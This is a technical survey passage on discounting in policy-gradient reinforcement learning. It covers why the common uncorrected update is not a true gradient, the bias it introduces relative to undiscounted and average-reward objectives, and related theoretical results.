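2. The weight of state 1 is 1, because every episode starts there. The weight of state 2 is (1−γ)p, because the agent reaches it with probability p.
3. Only the value of state 1 depends on θ1, so the first component of the update is F_1 = γσ'(θ1)q. Both values depend on θ2, so the second component is F_2 = γpσ'(θ2) + (1−γ)pσ'(θ2) = pσ'(θ2).
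4. Raising θ1 changes F_2 at the rate σ'(θ1)σ'(θ2), while raising θ2 changes F_1 at the rate γσ'(θ1)σ'(θ2).

The difference between the two rates is

(1−γ)σ'(θ1)σ'(θ2),

which is positive for every θ1 and θ2 whenever γ is below 1. The update therefore fails the test everywhere, and no function has it as its gradient, even locally.

In this task, J_γ = γpq and J_1 = pq, so it is easy to compare the update with the two exact gradients.

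| | Component for θ1 | Component for θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J_γ | γσ'(θ1)q | γpσ'(θ2) |
| Gradient of J_1 | σ'(θ1)q | pσ'(θ2) |
| Uncorrected update | γσ'(θ1)q | pσ'(θ2) |

The uncorrected update takes its first component from the gradient of J_γ and its second from the gradient of J_1. The decision in state 1 comes one step before the reward, so its action value discounts the reward once. The decision in state 2 earns the reward immediately, so only the outer factor, which the update omits, would have discounted it.

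We can see what the asymmetry means by following the update around a closed loop. Along any path, we can multiply each small change in a parameter by the matching component of the update and add up the products. If the update is the gradient of an objective, the sum is the change in that objective. Here, each small step adds γq times the change in p, plus p times the change in q. Now suppose we move the two probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, one at a time, until both are back where they started.

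| Change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while q = 0.1 | +0.08γ |
| q rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while p = 0.9 | +0.72 |
| p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while q = 0.9 | −0.72γ |
| q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while p = 0.1 | −0.08 |

The contributions add up to a net gain of 0.64(1−γ), which is 0.32 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0064 at γ = 0.99. Going round the loop in the other direction gives a loss of the same size. No objective can produce these totals, because the policy is the same at the end of the loop as at the beginning, so any objective would have the same value at both points and the contributions would have to add up to zero.

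The counterexample uses a tabular policy, so it doesn't depend on a neural network or shared parameters. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, so the update nearly passes the test in this task at the usual discount factors. However, small differences can build up over a long episode.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that the update is not a gradient in general, but in some special cases it is. If every episode lasts one step, the outer factor is always 1, so omitting it changes nothing. If the policy does not affect which states the agent visits, the weights d(s) are constant and the update is the gradient of the weighted sum of values. At γ = 1, the update is the exact gradient of J_1.

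Nota and Thomas also exclude several common modifications from the theorem:

- **Natural gradients.** These methods multiply the update by a matrix that depends on the current policy. This usually destroys the symmetry of the cross-derivatives even if the original update is an exact gradient, so failing the test would not show that a natural-gradient method lacks an objective.
- **Replay-weighted updates.** Some agents learn from a memory of steps taken by earlier policies. The weight of each state then depends on how often it appears in the memory, so the formula for d(s) no longer applies.
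- **Entropy terms.** Many methods add a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent exploring. The bonus adds terms to the update, and in some methods also to the values, that the proof does not include.
- **Fixed-batch surrogates.** For each batch of steps, PPO adjusts the policy to increase a function of the fixed data, called a surrogate objective. That function has a gradient like any other. When PPO collects a new batch with the new policy, however, it also gets a new function. The theorem concerns how the update varies as the policy, its data and its action values all change together.

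The last exclusion means that a PPO agent has an objective for each batch, but it may not have a single objective for the whole of training.

Most programs also average over the steps in a batch instead of summing over each episode. In the two-decision task, this divides the expected update by the average episode length, 1 + p. The cross-derivatives then agree only where γ(1 + p) = 1, which holds for at most one value of p, so the averaged update isn't a gradient over any region either.

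Together, these exclusions mean the theorem does not directly cover the complete update of most popular algorithms. But the excluded modifications don't provide the missing objective. Researchers introduced them to make training faster, more stable or more exploratory, and it would be a coincidence if they also restored the symmetry.

### Improvement without a gradient

An update can reliably improve an objective without being its gradient. It only has to point sufficiently uphill. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, which treats the uncorrected update as a biased version of the gradient of J_1, uses a standard condition from optimization theory. A direction u is an ascent direction for a function f if there are positive constants c1 and c2 such that

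∇f · u ≥ c1‖∇f‖² and ‖u‖ ≤ c2‖∇f‖.

The first inequality requires u to have a large enough component along the gradient, and the second limits its length.

The update in the two-decision task meets this condition for J_1, with c1 = γ and c2 = 1, if γ > 0. Both of its components are always positive, so following it pushes p and q towards 1, which is the best policy under either objective. An agent that follows the update would never travel round the closed loop, because half of the loop requires lowering a probability.

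The update in this task always points in the direction of steepest ascent for the function p^γ · q. Its length differs from the gradient's by a factor of p^(1−γ), which a step size that varied with p could correct. Such a rescaling is always possible locally when there are two parameters and the update isn't zero. It generally isn't possible with three or more parameters, so it generally isn't available for a large network.

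A broader guarantee holds for tabular policies. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected uncorrected update reaches the highest possible discounted return with any constant step size. For episodic tasks, they assume that episodes can start in any non-terminal state and always end eventually.

In the tabular case, the uncorrected update may have no objective of its own and still maximize J_γ, because each state has its own parameters. In every state, the update favours actions that are better than average under the discounted values, just as the exact gradient does. The omitted factor changes only how quickly the policy improves in one state relative to another.

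This reasoning fails when states share parameters, because a change that improves behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. The direction of the update then depends on how the states are weighted, and Nota and Thomas give an example in which the update approaches the worst possible policy. The update in that example does have an objective, because with only one parameter it is the derivative of some function of that parameter. An update with no objective can still lead to the best policy, so whether an update has an objective does not determine how good the resulting policy is.

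Other reinforcement learning methods also work without following a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapped procedure that trains many critics, is generally not gradient descent on any function. Nota and Thomas point out that it still converges under standard conditions when the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It can diverge with neural networks and other nonlinear estimates. Nota and Thomas know of no comparable guarantee for the uncorrected update in general, and they consider it an open question why that update works in practice, especially in episodic tasks.

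The view that the update follows no objective is therefore correct in a narrow sense, because we can't assume that the update follows the gradient of some function. This doesn't imply that training lacks direction or that the resulting policy performs poorly under J_γ or J_1.

### How published papers describe the update

Nota and Thomas also examined how well researchers understood the update they used. To avoid choosing papers that suited their argument, they reviewed the paper behind every policy-gradient algorithm in the stable-baselines library: A2C/A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All except the PPO paper appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. They read the papers' theory and pseudocode and inspected several implementations, including code from the original researchers or their organizations for five of the eight algorithms.

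They asked three questions about each algorithm:

1. Does the actor's update omit the outer discount factor?
2. If so, does the paper acknowledge this?
3. Does the paper make any false or misleading claim about how the update relates to an objective?

All eight algorithms omitted the outer factor, and only one paper acknowledged the omission. The A3C and ACKTR papers contained false statements about gradients, and the SAC paper overstated the support for its interpretation. Two more papers presented the exact gradient of J_γ and then used an update without the outer factor, without explaining how the two were connected. Nota and Thomas judged the ACER paper misleading but not strictly false.

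*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), the A3C paper, had 2,859 citations by February 2020. Mnih and colleagues define R_t as the discounted return from step t and state that ∇log π(A_t | S_t) · R_t is an "unbiased estimate" of the gradient of the expected value of R_t. Summed over an episode, this expression estimates the uncorrected update instead. In the two-decision task, the expected discounted return from the start is γpq, and its slope with respect to θ2 is γpσ'(θ2), but the summed expression gives pσ'(θ2). Mnih and colleagues describe gradient ascent in such methods as "typically approximate", but they don't mention this approximation.

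The ACKTR paper makes a similar mistake in an equation. It defines the objective as the discounted return and then equates that return's gradient with a sum of ∇log π terms, each multiplied by an advantage, with no factor of γ^t. ACKTR uses natural gradients, so Nota and Thomas criticize only the equation, not the algorithm's full update.

An appendix to *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) acknowledges that policy-gradient methods usually discount the rewards but not the states, and so do not optimize the true discounted objective. Citing Thomas's 2014 paper, it says they instead "optimize average reward, with the discount serving to reduce variance". But Thomas proved this only for natural actor-critics in continuing tasks, and only under a condition on how the policy affects the states it visits.

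In 2020, Nota and Thomas called the SAC statement erroneous based on their theorem. In the revision, they withdrew that argument because the theorem covers episodic tasks, whereas SAC uses a replay memory and entropy terms in a continuing setting. They left open whether SAC maximizes average reward and objected only that the cited paper does not show that it does.

The appendix to *Soft Actor-Critic* also proposes an explicit objective: the discounted return from every state the agent visits, plus an entropy bonus, weighted by how often the current policy visits that state. In a continuing task without the bonus, maximizing this is the same as maximizing average reward. In an episodic task it is neither J_γ nor J_1. Adding up the discounted returns from all visited states counts the reward at step t with a weight of

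1 + γ + … + γ^t = (1−γ^(t+1))/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, this weight rises from 1 for the first reward towards 100 for late ones. The objective's exact gradient would also include the policy's effect on how often each state is visited, which the uncorrected update leaves out.

The ACER paper shows how much the survey's third question depends on judgement. It correctly calls its formula a "discounted approximation" to the policy gradient, then lists several quantities that can replace the advantage "without introducing bias". Nota and Thomas accept that these replacements add no further bias, but argue that readers will take the phrase to mean that the formula is unbiased. They did not consider the PPO paper misleading, because it describes gradient steps on a fixed batch.

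The survey covers only one library and deep reinforcement learning, so it cannot measure how common such errors are across the field. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) classifies implementations without the outer factor as incorrect, but says they do not necessarily cause significant errors.

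## The view that discounting is a biased way of maximizing the total

An update that isn't the gradient of any function can still approximate the gradient of one. On this view, the objective is the undiscounted total, J_1, and γ is a setting of the method that estimates its gradient. The uncorrected update estimates that gradient by using the discounted action value in place of the undiscounted one. Lowering γ makes the estimate less noisy (lower variance) but also makes it wrong on average (biased).

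### γ as a setting of the estimator

Schulman and colleagues introduced generalized advantage estimation, which PPO commonly uses to estimate advantages. Their problem statement has no discount, so they call the uncorrected update the "discounted approximation" and describe it as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient.

Discounting can greatly reduce the noise in a return. Suppose the reward at each of 1,000 steps contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the undiscounted return then has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with about 7 for the discounted return at γ = 0.99. Estimating the average discounted return to a given precision therefore takes about a twentieth as many episodes as estimating the average undiscounted return.

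The size of the bias depends on how long an action's effects last. Schulman and colleagues define a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later, compared with what the policy does on average. The undiscounted advantage is the sum of these effects over all delays. The discounted advantage multiplies the effect after k steps by γ^k, so the bias is small if effects fade within about 1/(1−γ) steps.

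In their robot simulations a step lasts 0.01 seconds, so the effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is one second. That may be long enough to credit a robot for recovering from a stumble, but it is far too short to credit a game player for saving a key that opens a door ten minutes later.

The method has a second setting, λ, which controls how heavily the advantage estimate relies on the critic. Setting λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas setting γ below 1 adds bias that neither a perfect critic nor more data can remove. Schulman and colleagues warn that a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples. Yet their best results on a two-legged robot came from γ between 0.99 and 0.995, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

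*Group Policy Gradient* adopts the same formulation and replaces the critic with average returns from a group of episodes. It proves that its estimates approach the true policy gradient as the group grows, but only for a task without discounting.

### An exact formula for the bias

Nota derived a formula for the difference between the uncorrected update and the gradient of J_1. The derivation starts from the definition of discounted value. The expected reward at step t is the value of the current state minus γ times the value of the next one:

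E[R_t] = E[V_γ(S_t) − γV_γ(S_{t+1})].

Adding this up over an episode gives J_1 on the left. On the right, the value of every state after the first appears twice, with a weight of 1 from its own step and −γ from the step before, which leaves 1−γ. The first state has no step before it and keeps its weight of 1. The terminal state has a value of zero. The result is

J_1 = E[V_γ(S_0)] + (1−γ) · E[V_γ(S_1) + V_γ(S_2) + …] = Σ_s d(s) · V_γ(s),

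where d(s) is the same weight that Nota and Thomas used to rewrite the uncorrected update.

The identity holds for every γ from 0 to 1. For example, an episode with three rewards of 1 has a total of 3. At γ = 0.9, the discounted values of its three states are 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The identity then gives the same total, since 2.71 + 0.1 × (1.9 + 1) = 3.

A change in the policy changes both the values and the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

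∇J_1 = Σ_s d(s) · ∇V_γ(s) + Σ_s V_γ(s) · ∇d(s).

The first sum is the uncorrected update. The second sum, which the update omits, is the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. Thomas had found the same omission when comparing the update with the average reward in continuing tasks. Nota's identity extends the comparison to episodic tasks.

In the two-decision task from the non-gradient proof, state 2 has a value of q and a weight of (1−γ)p, so the dropped term is (1−γ)σ'(θ1)q for the first decision and zero for the second. For the first decision, adding the dropped term to the update's γσ'(θ1)q gives σ'(θ1)q, the exact slope of J_1. At γ = 0.99, the update is therefore 1% too small for the first decision and exact for the second.

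The error grows with the delay between an action and its reward. The exact gradient of J_1 gives an action full credit for its effect on a reward k steps later, while the uncorrected update gives it only a fraction γ^k of that credit, so the missing share is 1−γ^k.

### How large the bias can be

The policy affects the weights d(s) only through a term containing 1−γ. Nota uses this to prove that the size of the dropped term is at most (1−γ) times a constant. The constant is the product of the number of states, the largest possible total reward, and a limit on how quickly the expected number of visits to a state can change with the parameters.

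The last of these bounds is extremely loose. The proof allows the sensitivity of the visits to grow at every step by a factor equal to the number of states times the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, the bound on this sensitivity after ten steps is more than 10¹³ times the bound for the policy. Nota calls the bound crude and only needs it to be finite.

A direct calculation gives a much smaller constant. Since 1−γ^k is at most k(1−γ), adding up the missing credit over an episode of T steps shows that the dropped term is at most about

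(1−γ) · G · R_max · T³/6,

where G is the largest possible size of ∇log π. But the same method limits the whole gradient of J_1 to about G · R_max · T²/2. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the bias is more than three times the limit on the gradient. It becomes the smaller of the two only when the effective horizon exceeds about a third of the episode. Proportionality to 1−γ is therefore little comfort at the discount factors that most experimenters use.

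The bias can also reverse the direction of learning. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later, let p be the probability of choosing the early reward. The total is J_1 = 2 − p, so its gradient lowers p. The uncorrected update is

p(1−p)(1 − 2γ²),

which raises p whenever γ is below 0.707. At γ = 0.5, the dropped term is one and a half times as large as the true gradient and outweighs it. Nota and Thomas show that training at this γ drives p to 1, which gives the lowest total and the highest discounted return.

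For a fixed γ, then, the update may be better described as maximizing J_γ. Wang and colleagues prove this for tabular policies (see the previous section). For more general policies, they compare the average update per step with the corresponding average for the exact gradient of J_γ, and the difference is again at most a constant times 1−γ. The constant depends on how soon episodes are likely to end.

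When γ is close enough to 1, the update is therefore close to the gradients of both J_γ and J_1, as expected, since in episodic tasks J_γ approaches J_1 as γ approaches 1. The size of the bias alone is no reason to describe an agent with a fixed γ as maximizing one objective rather than the other.

### Raising γ during training

The case for J_1 is stronger if γ rises as training proceeds. Nota proves a convergence theorem for this procedure. If update i has step size α_i and discount factor γ_i, the theorem requires that

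Σ α_i = ∞, Σ α_i² < ∞ and α_i ≥ c(1−γ_i),

for some positive constant c. The first two conditions are standard for gradient ascent: the steps must add up to an unlimited distance but also shrink quickly enough. The third requires 1−γ to shrink at least as fast as the step size. A step size of 1/i with an effective horizon of i steps satisfies all three, so the horizon would be 100 steps at update 100 and 1,000 steps at update 1,000.

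Under these conditions, J_1 converges to a finite value and its gradient converges to zero, as with exact gradient ascent. The bias in each update is at most a constant times the step size α_i, and the parameters move by α_i times the update, so over all of training the bias can move them by at most a constant times Σ α_i², which is finite. The steps along the true gradient have no such limit. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had proved a general result of this kind in 2000 for gradient methods with errors.

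Any finite constant is enough for this argument, so the loose bound doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it does leave the theorem with no useful estimate of how long training must last. The theorem also guarantees less than the paper's conclusion, which refers to convergence to the optimal policy. The gradient can also be zero at a policy that is only locally optimal, or at a saddle point.

The theorem assumes a finite task, a maximum episode length and exact expected updates, with no sampling noise and no errors in the critic. But the reason for discounting was to reduce noise. The theorem shows that the bias from discounting can disappear as γ rises, but it doesn't account for the noise reduction that is lost as well. Nota also assumes a limit on ∇log π, and concedes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a fixed γ below 1, because the step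 size must fall to zero while that agent's 1−γ stays constant.

### Between two discount factors

Tang and colleagues derived a more general identity, which relates the values for any two discount factors γ and γ', with γ' the higher:

V_γ'(s) = V_γ(s) + (γ'−γ) · E[V_γ(S_1) + γ'V_γ(S_2) + γ'²V_γ(S_3) + …],

where the agent starts in state s. Setting γ' to 1 and averaging over starting states gives Nota's identity. Tang and colleagues describe the uncorrected update as a partial gradient of the undiscounted objective. It is the direction that would raise J_1 fastest if the policy could change the values V_γ but not the weights on the states.

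They also explain why an algorithm might leave out the other part. Estimating it requires treating V_γ as a reward and summing it over the rest of the episode under the higher discount factor, which brings back the long, noisy sums that discounting was supposed to avoid. The omission is understandable, but following a partial gradient can still lower the function, as the choice between the early and late rewards shows.

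The derivation assumes that an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. Many robot simulations instead stop at 1,000 steps, wherever the robot is. A robot in the same position may have 900 steps left or 9, so its expected total reward depends on the time as well as the position. Adding the step number to the state makes the result valid again.

The identity also provides a way to estimate values for a high discount factor from values for a lower one. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives a series, and stopping after K substitutions leaves an error of at most

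((γ'−γ)/(1−γ))^(K+1) · R_max/(1−γ').

Suppose every reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and γ' is 0.999, so the two values are 100 and 1,000. The first three approximations to the second value are 100, 190 and 271, and each further term removes a tenth of the remaining error. The error falls below 1% at K = 43. Each term uses values from later states in the recorded episode, so a higher K reduces bias but tends to add noise.

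The same series applies to the weights on the updates. With K = 0, step t has a weight of γ^t, which gives the exact gradient of J_γ. As K grows, the weight approaches γ'^t, and with γ' = 1 this gives the uncorrected update. The two updates are therefore the ends of one family, and an algorithm can use any update between them.

Tang and colleagues tested both ideas in PPO on simulated robots and scored the agents by undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. Mixing in the K = 1 estimate with a weight of 0.01 generally gave better results than γ = 0.99 alone, while raising γ to 0.999 generally gave worse ones. They had tuned the learning rate for standard PPO and kept it for every variant, so the agent with γ = 0.999 might have done better with a learning rate tuned for it.

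In the other test, Tang and colleagues used K = 100 and γ' = 0.999, so the weights fall from 1 at the start of an episode to about 0.37 at the end. This also generally beat standard PPO, which weights all steps equally. They suggest that late actions should get less weight because the time limit leaves them little time to affect the score. If so, some outer discounting can help even when the objective is the undiscounted total.

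### Fictitious discounts in long episodes

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call a discount fictitious when it is part of the algorithm but not the task. They consider episodes of exactly H steps and score a policy by its undiscounted reward per step. Unlike Nota, they analyse updates from sampled episodes and compare the result with the best of all policies, including those that change with the time remaining.

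They tie the discount factor to the episode length H by setting γ = 1 − H^(−σ), with σ between 0 and 1, so the effective horizon is H^σ. With H = 1,000 and σ = 2/3, this gives the familiar γ = 0.99.

Their first algorithm uses the uncorrected update but discards the last part of each episode, where too few rewards remain for a reliable advantage estimate. With enough training, the best policy it finds will, with high probability, fall short of the best possible score by at most a small error plus a bias term. The main part of the bias term shrinks like H^(−σ/2). The second algorithm restores the outer discount factor, and its bias term shrinks like H^(−σ). If H grows from 1,000 to 8,000 with σ = 2/3, the main part of the bias halves for the first algorithm and falls to a quarter for the second.

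It is odd that restoring the outer factor should help maximize J_1, whose exact gradient doesn't contain that factor. But the comparison is between upper bounds on the two algorithms' bias, and the true bias of either may be much smaller. The bound for the second algorithm may be better partly because its update is nearly the exact gradient of J_γ, which is easier to analyse.

The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that, under every deterministic policy that ignores the time, the agent can get from any state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. In a finite task, the influence of the starting state then fades exponentially. This assumption is a strict version of Schulman and colleagues' condition for a small bias, that the effects of an action soon fade. It excludes tasks where the agent can make irreversible mistakes, such as breaking a robot or losing the last life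 in a game.

The first algorithm's bias bound depends heavily on how quickly the influence fades. If the influence is multiplied by α at each step, the main part of the bound contains the factor 1/(1−α)⁴. At α = 0.99, this factor alone is 10⁸, so the bound would be meaningful only for extremely long episodes. The proofs also require a tabular policy, a positive probability of starting in every state and an extra term in the objective that keeps action probabilities away from zero.

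### Why not train at γ = 1?

If the total is the real objective, the obvious alternative to discounting is to set γ to 1 and accept the extra noise. Lee and Ryu identify two problems with this that are unrelated to noise and arise even in tiny tasks where every policy has a finite total.

In the first, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1, after which nothing more happens. The best policy is to stay forever, for a total of 0. A policy that leaves with even a tiny probability at each step will leave eventually, so its total is −1. The total jumps from −1 to 0 when the probability reaches zero, so there is no gradient to follow towards the better policy. Discounting removes the jump. At γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves with probability 0.001 per step has a discounted return of about −0.09, which rises smoothly to 0 as the probability falls.

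In the second, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1. Without discounting, both actions have an optimal value of 1, because an agent that stays can still leave later. A value-based agent trained at γ = 1 could therefore learn the optimal action values perfectly, always pick an action with the highest value, and still stay for ever without receiving any reward. With γ = 0.99, staying for one step lowers the value to 0.99, so leaving is the only optimal action.

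Lee and Ryu avoid both problems by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability. Neural-network policies usually do this because their final layer is a softmax, a function that converts any set of numbers into positive probabilities.

All such policies can reach the same states from any given state, although with different probabilities. The same states are therefore recurrent under every such policy, meaning that the agent is certain to return to them, and the rest are transient, meaning that it eventually leaves them for good. If totals are finite, the expected reward in a recurrent state must be zero, since the agent would otherwise collect it without end. Only the transient states contribute to the total, and the expected number of visits to each is finite.

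Lee and Ryu call these expected numbers the transient visitation measure. They use it in place of discounted visit counts to prove a policy gradient theorem for γ = 1, and show that the total varies continuously among policies of this kind. In the second example, every such policy eventually leaves and earns 1, so the problem does not arise.

In the first example, every such policy also eventually leaves and earns −1, so training cannot approach the optimal total of 0. The convergence results therefore concern the best total that policies with positive probabilities can approach. If no reward is negative, that total equals the true optimum.

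A natural-gradient method approaches that total with an error that shrinks like 1/k after k updates if the step size is constant, and exponentially if the step size grows suitably. A second method follows the ordinary gradient but keeps every action probability above a fixed minimum, and it approaches the best policy that satisfies this constraint. In tests on two small grid tasks, the natural-gradient method approached the optimum, and the second method got closer to it as the minimum fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

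These guarantees are for exact gradients. Lee and Ryu also analyse a sampled version of the natural-gradient method, assuming a simulator that can start from any state. Halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the number of samples by about 32 with constant step sizes and about 4 with growing ones.

The requirement that every policy have a finite total excludes loops in which an agent can gain or lose reward forever. Language-model training with a single reward at the end meets this requirement. But all the convergence proofs are for tabular policies, and Lee and Ryu leave neural networks to future work. They also leave open whether ordinary gradient ascent converges with a softmax policy at γ = 1, even for a tabular policy with exact gradients.

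## The view that discounted control with function approximation is ill-posed

The accounts so far compare training with J_γ or J_1 and assume that a discounted agent has a well-defined problem to solve. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) reject this assumption for control (learning how to act) in continuing tasks with function approximation. An optimization problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number. Here the candidates are policies, and Naik and colleagues argue that the usual definition of discounted optimality does not give each policy a single number.

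They consider this combination of conditions unavoidable in the long run. Tasks such as routing internet packets or cooling a data centre have no natural end, and the world is too large for a table with an entry for every state.

### A partial order over policies

Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value V_γ(s) is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state s. This definition gives only a partial order, because it does not rank two policies when each is better in some states.

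This is not a problem for tabular policies, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is best in every state. But a neural network may be unable to represent that policy, and the policies it can represent may include none that is best in every state.

A task with two states is enough to show the problem. The states alternate whatever the agent does, and they look the same to the agent, so it must behave the same way in both. Action x gives a reward of 1.2 in the first state and 0 in the second, while action y gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The table gives the values at γ = 0.8.

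| Policy | Value from first state | Value from second state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.6 |
| Always y | 2.22 | 2.78 | 0.5 |
| x in the first state, y in the second | 5.56 | 5.44 | 1.1 |

The last policy is the best in both states, but this agent cannot represent it. Of the other two, x is better from the first state and y from the second. Randomizing between them does not help. If the agent chooses x with probability p, its values in the two states are (0.8 + 0.4p)/0.36 and (1 − 0.04p)/0.36, so increasing p raises the first and lowers the second. Under the definition, then, none of the policies available to this agent is better than another.

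In this task the conflict disappears when γ exceeds 0.833, because x is then better from both states. It returns if the agent alternates between the states more slowly. Suppose the agent spends 100 steps at a time in each state and has just entered the second. At γ = 0.99, the rewards from x start 100 steps later than those from y, so they count for only 37% as much. From that point, y has the higher value unless the rewards from x are more than 2.7 times as large.

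### Choosing which states count

One way to get a single number is to take a weighted average of the values over states. If the weights are the probabilities of starting in each state, this average is J_γ. In the two-state task at γ = 0.8, J_γ is higher for x if the agent starts in the first state with probability greater than 1/11, and for y otherwise.

Naik and colleagues reject this choice for continuing tasks because it gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states, and may spend most of its time in states quite unlike them. If it always starts in the second state, maximizing J_γ leads it to choose y. It then gets its first reward one step sooner, but earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.6.

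Using another fixed set of weights would amount to evaluating the agent on a task with different starting states, and the designer would have to supply the weights to the agent. The natural alternative is to weight each state by D(s), the fraction of time the agent spends there. The weighted value is then the average reward divided by 1−γ, by the identity that Thomas used to analyse natural actor-critics.

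*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces this identity to a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan. In the two-state task at γ = 0.8, the agent spends half its time in each state, so the weighted value is 3 for x and 2.5 for y. Multiplying these by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives the average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A different γ would change the weighted values but not the ranking of the policies.

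The identity extends to any fixed schedule of discount weights with a finite sum. It fails for hyperbolic discounting, whose weights decrease so slowly that their sum is infinite. It also fails when the discount depends on the transition, as *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) points out. This second exception matters for episodic tasks, because setting the discount to zero is one way to mark the end of an episode in a continuous stream of experience.

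Raising γ towards 1 also leads to average reward, provided that the average doesn't depend on the starting state. The quantity (1−γ)V_γ(s) then approaches the same number in every state, so the weights on the states no longer matter. Naik and colleagues consider this impractical because nobody knows in advance how high γ must be, and most algorithms become less stable as it rises.

### Why greedy learners do not maximize average reward

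Despite the identity, whether a discounted algorithm maximizes average reward can depend on its γ. Naik and colleagues show this with a task that has only one decision. From state 0, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after a delay of five steps. Either way, the agent eventually returns to state 0 and chooses again.

Suppose each loop takes five steps and the right loop's reward comes on the last step. The average reward is 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right. At γ = 0.8, however, the value of state 0 is 1.49 if the agent always goes left and 1.22 if it always goes right. An agent that learns discounted values and acts greedily therefore goes left. It goes right only when γ exceeds 0.841.

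The identity still holds. Averaged over the five states of its loop, the discounted value is 1.0 for left and 2.0 for right, and multiplying by 0.2 gives the two average rewards. Going right takes the agent through states that have high values because the larger reward is close. But the greedy choice compares values only at state 0, so it leaves out the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. The uncorrected policy-gradient update leaves out the same effect.

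Naik and colleagues acknowledge that γ would be a mere tuning parameter in an algorithm that maximized the visit-weighted value, but in Q-learning and similar methods, γ changes the problem that the agent solves. This complaint is separate from the one about the partial order. The two-choice task is small enough for a table, and at γ = 0.8 going left is unambiguously optimal under the discounted definition, although a designer who cares about average reward would not want the agent to go left.

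### Is the problem really undefined?

Against this view, J_γ gives every policy a single number, so it is an objective even though it depends on where the agent starts. Zhang and colleagues define performance this way, and the policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of J_γ for any smooth class of policies. The best policy under J_γ may not be best from other starting states, which Dewanto and Gallagher call non-uniform optimality. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also notes that the discounted objective depends on the starting distribution, whereas average reward does not.

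Naik and colleagues knew of this option and rejected it as unsuitable. Their reasons show that J_γ is a poor objective for an agent that starts once and never returns, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

The partial order can also arise without discounting. Suppose the two-state task ends after 1,000 steps and γ is 1. From the start, x earns 600 and y earns 500. With one step left in the second state, y earns 1 and x earns nothing, so neither policy is best from every point in the episode. Comparing total reward from the start ranks x above y, and Naik and colleagues accept the sum of rewards over an episode as a natural objective. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring a policy in a restricted class to have the best value everywhere. Discounting matters because it makes the choice of best policy still depend on the starting state in a task that never ends.

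Average reward avoids this dependence only under further assumptions. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives an example with two separate loops, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step and the other −1. A policy that stays in the loop where it starts has an average reward of 1 or −1, depending on the starting state. If different policies do better from different starting states, average reward also gives only a partial order of policies. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) adds that the long-run average need not exist. Researchers therefore commonly assume that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever the starting state.

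Even then, average reward doesn't count the rewards the agent receives before it reaches a steady state. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if an episodic task ends in a terminal state that lasts forever and gives no reward, every policy has an average reward of zero.

Naik and colleagues also say that a total order guarantees the existence of a best representable policy. This is true for any finite set of policies, but it can fail for an infinite set. In the two-state task, a softmax policy can make x almost certain but never fully certain, so its average reward approaches 0.6 without reaching it. This minor problem affects both discounted and average-reward objectives.

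### Average-reward research since 2019

Naik's 2024 thesis still treats average reward as the goal, but it keeps discounted algorithms. It improves them with reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward.

In the two-state task with γ = 0.99, always choosing x is worth 60.3 from the first state and 59.7 from the second. The average reward contributes 0.6/(1−γ) = 60 to both values, so the states differ only in the remaining +0.3 and −0.3. Centering removes the large constant, which a network would otherwise have to learn along with the small difference.

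Naik tested the method on a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs arriving at a group of servers. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 with ordinary Q-learning and 0.5 with centering. In another test, a DQN had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. It learned nothing useful in 100,000 steps when γ was 0.99 or higher, but with centering it learned well at discount factors up to 1. At γ = 1, the centered form of Q-learning is an average-reward algorithm. The discount factor is again a setting of the method, as it is for Schulman and colleagues in episodic tasks.

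Other researchers have adopted the 2019 argument largely unchanged. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, train agents to meet requirements on endless behaviour, such as returning to some place again and again. They cite the argument as a reason for using average reward, although they call discounting only "often incompatible" with function approximation.

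*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) repeats the partial-order argument and trains its price-setting agents on average profit with a version of soft actor-critic. It still uses discounted profit to judge whether an agent would gain by departing from the learned prices.

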